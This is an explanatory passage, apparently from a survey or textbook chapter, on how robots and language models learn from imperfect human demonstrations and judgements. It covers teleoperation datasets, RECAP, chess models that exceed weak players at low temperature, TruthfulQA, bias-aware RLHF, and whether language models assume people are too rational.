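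Three novices then each recorded 30 attempts at passing an object from one robot hand to the other. The one who received advice succeeded in 87% of attempts, and the two who did not succeeded in 67% and 53%. Only one person received advice, so the difference could easily reflect personal skill. Success meant making three errors or fewer, apparently by the system's own count, so the advised novice may partly have learned to satisfy its checks. Narayanan and colleagues did not train policies on the recordings, so it is unclear whether the advice produced better training data.

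Better equipment and more practice also help. The Maniformer team found that an experienced operator succeeded at opening doors, wiping a whiteboard and carrying boxes 80% to 87% of the time with an arm that rigidly followed commands, and 100% of the time with one that yielded on contact. Six operators processed at least twice as many items an hour after five to seven weeks of practice. A dataset that spans those weeks therefore contains several levels of skill, even if only one person recorded it.

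### Doing better than the operators

A policy trained on the operators' best moments can be faster than a typical operator, but Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it is still limited to behaviour in the training data. A robot can go beyond that behaviour by practising the task itself, using reinforcement learning.

Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025) describes a method of this kind called RECAP. It starts with human demonstrations of many tasks and adds the robot's own experience and corrections from people. A second model, the value function, predicts how much reward will follow from each situation. An action's advantage is how much better things go after it than the value function predicted. RECAP turns the advantage into a yes-or-no label and gives it to the policy as an extra input. The policy learns what people and robots do under each label, and developers can then set the label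 to "yes" to get the corresponding behaviour.

Suppose finishing sooner earns more reward, and the value function predicts that a robot halfway through folding a shirt will need another 20 seconds. An operator takes a detour and finishes in 25 seconds, so the detour is labelled "no". The robot's own attempt takes 15 seconds and is labelled "yes". The policy can learn from both without copying the detour, whereas a filter would have to discard the slow demonstration. If the robot keeps trying and the developers keep retraining both models, the robot can become faster than any of its operators. But according to the paper, giving the label too much weight can push a policy towards extreme, aggressive movements.

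A robot trained with RECAP can outperform its operators only as measured by the reward function, which the developers supply. T-REX, which also aims to outperform demonstrators, infers its reward function from ranked demonstrations.

### Why better performance is not goal inference

These experiments are good evidence about performance, since results such as folded shirts are easy to count. They provide little evidence about whether a system has worked out what a person wants, because the researchers had already decided what the robot should achieve. Lee and colleagues chose examples of success, Yu and colleagues chose a pace, and Physical Intelligence chose a reward function. A cloned policy contains no estimate of the operator's reward function that anyone could check against her real goals.

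The Maniformer team points out that a demonstration records what the robot did, but not necessarily why the operator did it. For example, one person teaching a robot to open a microwave might move its arm slowly past a glass for fear of breaking it, while another might move it just as slowly because the controls are difficult. A filter that prefers quick demonstrations may remove both. A policy trained on the remaining demonstrations might then open the door more often but pass closer to the glass, and a test that counts opened doors would record only the improvement.

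Researchers could test goal inference with the same equipment by giving the operators different goals, as Ho and colleagues did with coloured tiles. They might tell half the operators that the glass is fragile and the rest that it is unbreakable. A learner would have to work out from each person's recordings whether the glass mattered to them, and then decide how close to get to the glass in a kitchen where it stands somewhere else.

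## Language models trained on imperfect human writing and judgement

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. This is also behavioural cloning, if we treat the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. Developers then usually add supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate answers that people wrote as examples.

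Unlike the operators in a robot dataset, who usually attempt the same few tasks, people who write web pages may be trying to inform, sell, joke or deceive. Pretraining fits one probability distribution to all their text without inferring a reward function for any writer. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* that editing also removes mistakes and bad reasoning from books and articles, so the remaining text may give a false impression of how people behave.

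### Chess games by weak players

Chess is a good place to study what cloning does to mistakes because players all want to win and ratings measure how well they play. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on the written records of games from the website Lichess. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The models were never given the rules or shown a board. The researchers then rated each model from 300 games against a chess program.

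The first two models both reached a rating of around 1500, well above anyone they had learned from, but only at a low temperature. Temperature (τ) controls how randomly a model picks from its predictions. The usual method raises each option's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1.

At temperature τ = 1, a perfect clone plays each move as often as the players did. Zhang and colleagues prove that, if the players contributed equally, its average result cannot be better than the best player's. At a low temperature, the model instead nearly always plays the most popular move, as if the players had voted. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position and the rest split evenly among three blunders. The model plays the best move 40% of the time at τ = 1, 57% at τ = 0.5 and 99.7% at τ = 0.1.

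Sampling from a clone of one Boltzmann-rational person at temperature τ multiplies the clone's β by 1/τ. At τ = 0.1, a clone of somebody with β = 1 plays like somebody with β = 10.

The improvement came mostly from a few positions. In 100 games played by the model trained on the weakest players' games, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of best moves from 23% to 30%. The estimated chance of winning rose by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions.

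The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data lacked diversity. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but the same may not be true of 1500 and 2000 players. In positions common enough to compare, moves did vary less in this dataset than in the other two. The explanation is plausible but rests on only three datasets. The two successful models also reached only about 1500, so that may be the limit for networks this small.

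Voting makes a shared error more frequent. The commuter who wrongly believed there were roadworks took the slower route on 90% of mornings, and a clone of her sampled at τ = 0.5 would take it on 99%. Zhang and colleagues also caution that removing errors this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

### Misconceptions that many people repeat

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested language models on 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. They call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it is likely under the model's training distribution. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 predicted seven years of bad luck.

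The best model gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. The models answered at a temperature of zero, so low-temperature sampling, which helped in chess, did not prevent false answers here. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones, as would be expected if they had learned the popular answers better.

This trend may have other causes. "No comment" counted as truthful, which favoured small models that said little of substance. Lin and colleagues had also dropped many questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, so its errors on the remaining questions may reflect other weaknesses. However, larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions worded the same way, which suggests that the wording did not cause the trend.

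These results are now mainly of historical interest. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* introduced a revised version of the test in January 2025 and reported that the strongest model it tried, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, probably scored close to humans. The revision was necessary because TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, had shown that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the old multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) also tries to remove clues in the answers that make this possible, for example by controlling how many negations an answer contains. In *VeritasQA*, Aula-Blasco, Falcão and colleagues say the original test is starting to become outdated and offer a version in four languages.

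So a finished model need not repeat the misconceptions in its pretraining text. But newer models have had a lot of other training, and their training data may include the published questions and answers, so their scores do not show that imitation has stopped producing falsehoods.

### When people compare answers

Developers also train models on people's judgements through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Unlike pretraining, RLHF infers a reward function, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, the two-option version of the Boltzmann formula that T-REX also uses.

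The same problem therefore returns when people's mistakes are systematic. In a well-known psychology experiment, people read that Linda studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. Most then judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If three people in four prefer the wrong answer, a learner with β = 1 infers that it is better by ln 3, or about 1.1. As with the commuter, the learner would rate the wrong answer higher at any fixed positive β.

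*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* instead gives each comparison its own β. Another language model, the judge, estimates the probability D that the person's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to a half, and k sets how sharply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with D = 0.9 gets a β of 0.02 and a choice with D = 0.1 gets 0.98. If the judge gives those scores to the three wrong choices and the one right choice about Linda, the learner concludes that the right answer is better by 3.6. Because D depends on the answer chosen, somebody who avoids the trap keeps their full influence.

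The researchers tested this on a collection of about 29,000 questions designed to provoke 29 kinds of bias. They simulated the human judgements by marking the biased answer as preferred in a set share of comparisons, and trained a language model on the result. Before this training, the model chose the right answer 42.4% of the time. Afterwards it did so this often:

| Biased choices for each sound one | Fixed β = 1 | β varied by the judge |
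|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

When three in four simulated choices were biased, a quarter of the judgements were right, but the model trained with a fixed β was right only 1.8% of the time. Other fixed values of β did no better. Training a model to maximise reward has much the same effect as lowering the temperature, because it favours whichever answer scores higher.

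On a smaller set of 21 questions covering eight biases, the method scored 49.2%, compared with about 10% for a fixed β. The gain over the untrained model was not statistically significant.

The method depends heavily on the judge. On the larger collection, results improved by more than 80 percentage points over a fixed β for all 21 kinds of bias that the judge detected with over 85% accuracy. They improved by at most one point for the four it detected less than 55% of the time. The researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to reverse the judge's scores where it was consistently wrong, and they chose k and θ using the right answers, although the paper describes the system as learning without privileged information about the biases.

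These labels and settings are normative assumptions of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable. They are easy to defend in the Linda problem, where probability theory determines the right answer. But somebody who prefers a warm answer to a thorough one may be biased or may just like warmth, and the paper acknowledges the risk of paternalism in letting a language model decide which. The test included no biased judgements from real annotators, so it shows that the correction can work when the judge detects the bias, but not how often it would help in ordinary RLHF.

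### Language models as models of people

Some researchers now use language models in place of the Boltzmann formula to predict what a person with a given goal would do. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) describes a system in which a language model proposes possible preferences and estimates how likely the observed actions would be under each one. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each preference. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) applies a similar idea to a robot that has to work out what its human partner is trying to build.

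Such systems inherit any errors in the language model's assumptions about people. Liu and colleagues tested five models from 2024 on 9,831 choices between gambles, such as a certain $5 or an even chance of $10, for which they had data on people's choices. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting what people chose, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule of choosing the higher average payoff, while people's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule. GPT-4o's predictions were closer to the human choices when it was asked to predict monkeys' choices instead.

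Maximising the average payoff is a narrow standard of rationality, since somebody who dislikes risk can sensibly choose a smaller sum that is certain. For goal inference, though, how far people's choices depart from that standard matters more than whether the departure is called irrational. A learner that expects people to be more consistent than they are makes the same error as one that assumes too high a β.

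In a second task, the models judged how strongly 47 choices suggested that somebody liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's, and both were close to the ranking implied by the Boltzmann formula. Like the models, people evidently interpret others as more rational than they are. A language model can therefore agree with human observers about why somebody acted and still be wrong. Evans and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they compared their model with people's opinions of Alice's walk.

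Later studies partly support this finding. In one game, players pick a number from 0 to 100 and try to come closest to a fraction of the average, often two thirds. If the average is 40, the best guess is about 27, but a player who expects everyone to reason perfectly picks 0. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that models often lost this game by playing "too smart", whether their opponents were first-year students or experienced scientists. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) found that GPT-5's judgements of games were closer to the game-theoretic ideal than those of the earlier model o3, but further from people's.

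Other results suggest the opposite. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) found that models departed from ideal play in the same directions as people, but by more. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger and more advanced models answered more like humans in tasks about preferences, but often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs.

A forecasting task in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) shows why one correction may not be enough. It measured how far forecasters moved towards the latest figure, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it:

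| | Ideal | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable conditions | 0 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Unstable conditions | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.33 |

GPT-4 was closer to the ideal than the human forecasters were in stable conditions, but much further from it than they were in unstable ones. A system that used GPT-4 to predict their forecasts would therefore need different corrections for stable and unstable conditions.

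Training on records of human choices may not solve the problem either. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) tested Centaur models, which had been fine-tuned on human behavioural data, on a task where participants gathered clues before deciding. The models performed near chance and did not reproduce the human strategy.

### Why it is hard to trace a behaviour to its source

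Even when a model behaves like people, it may do so for different reasons. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had 12 models choose between standard and premium products. Like people, every model was more likely to choose the premium product after a cue such as "this is a treat" than after a practical cue. According to the theory they tested, such cues make people care less about price and more about quality. In the ten models where they could measure this, both changes appeared in only 26% of the combinations of model and cue. A learner that relied on one of these models could therefore predict a shopper's purchases correctly and still be wrong about how much she cares about price.

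The source of a behaviour is even harder to establish, because researchers who study commercial models usually cannot control how those models were trained. A bias might come from pretraining text, example answers, human comparisons or the training method. Liu and colleagues reasonably suggest that edited text makes people look too rational, but they did not test this by changing the text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that the usual training objectives would produce errors even from error-free text, and that flawed text may add more.

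Researchers can narrow down the causes by controlling the training data, as Zhang and colleagues did by limiting the ratings of the chess players. *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024) describes models trained on synthetic arithmetic problems. Their internal representations best predicted people's choices when the probabilities and amounts in the problems followed real-world distributions. These models had not learned from human decisions, so a resemblance to human choices does not prove that a model copied them from people.
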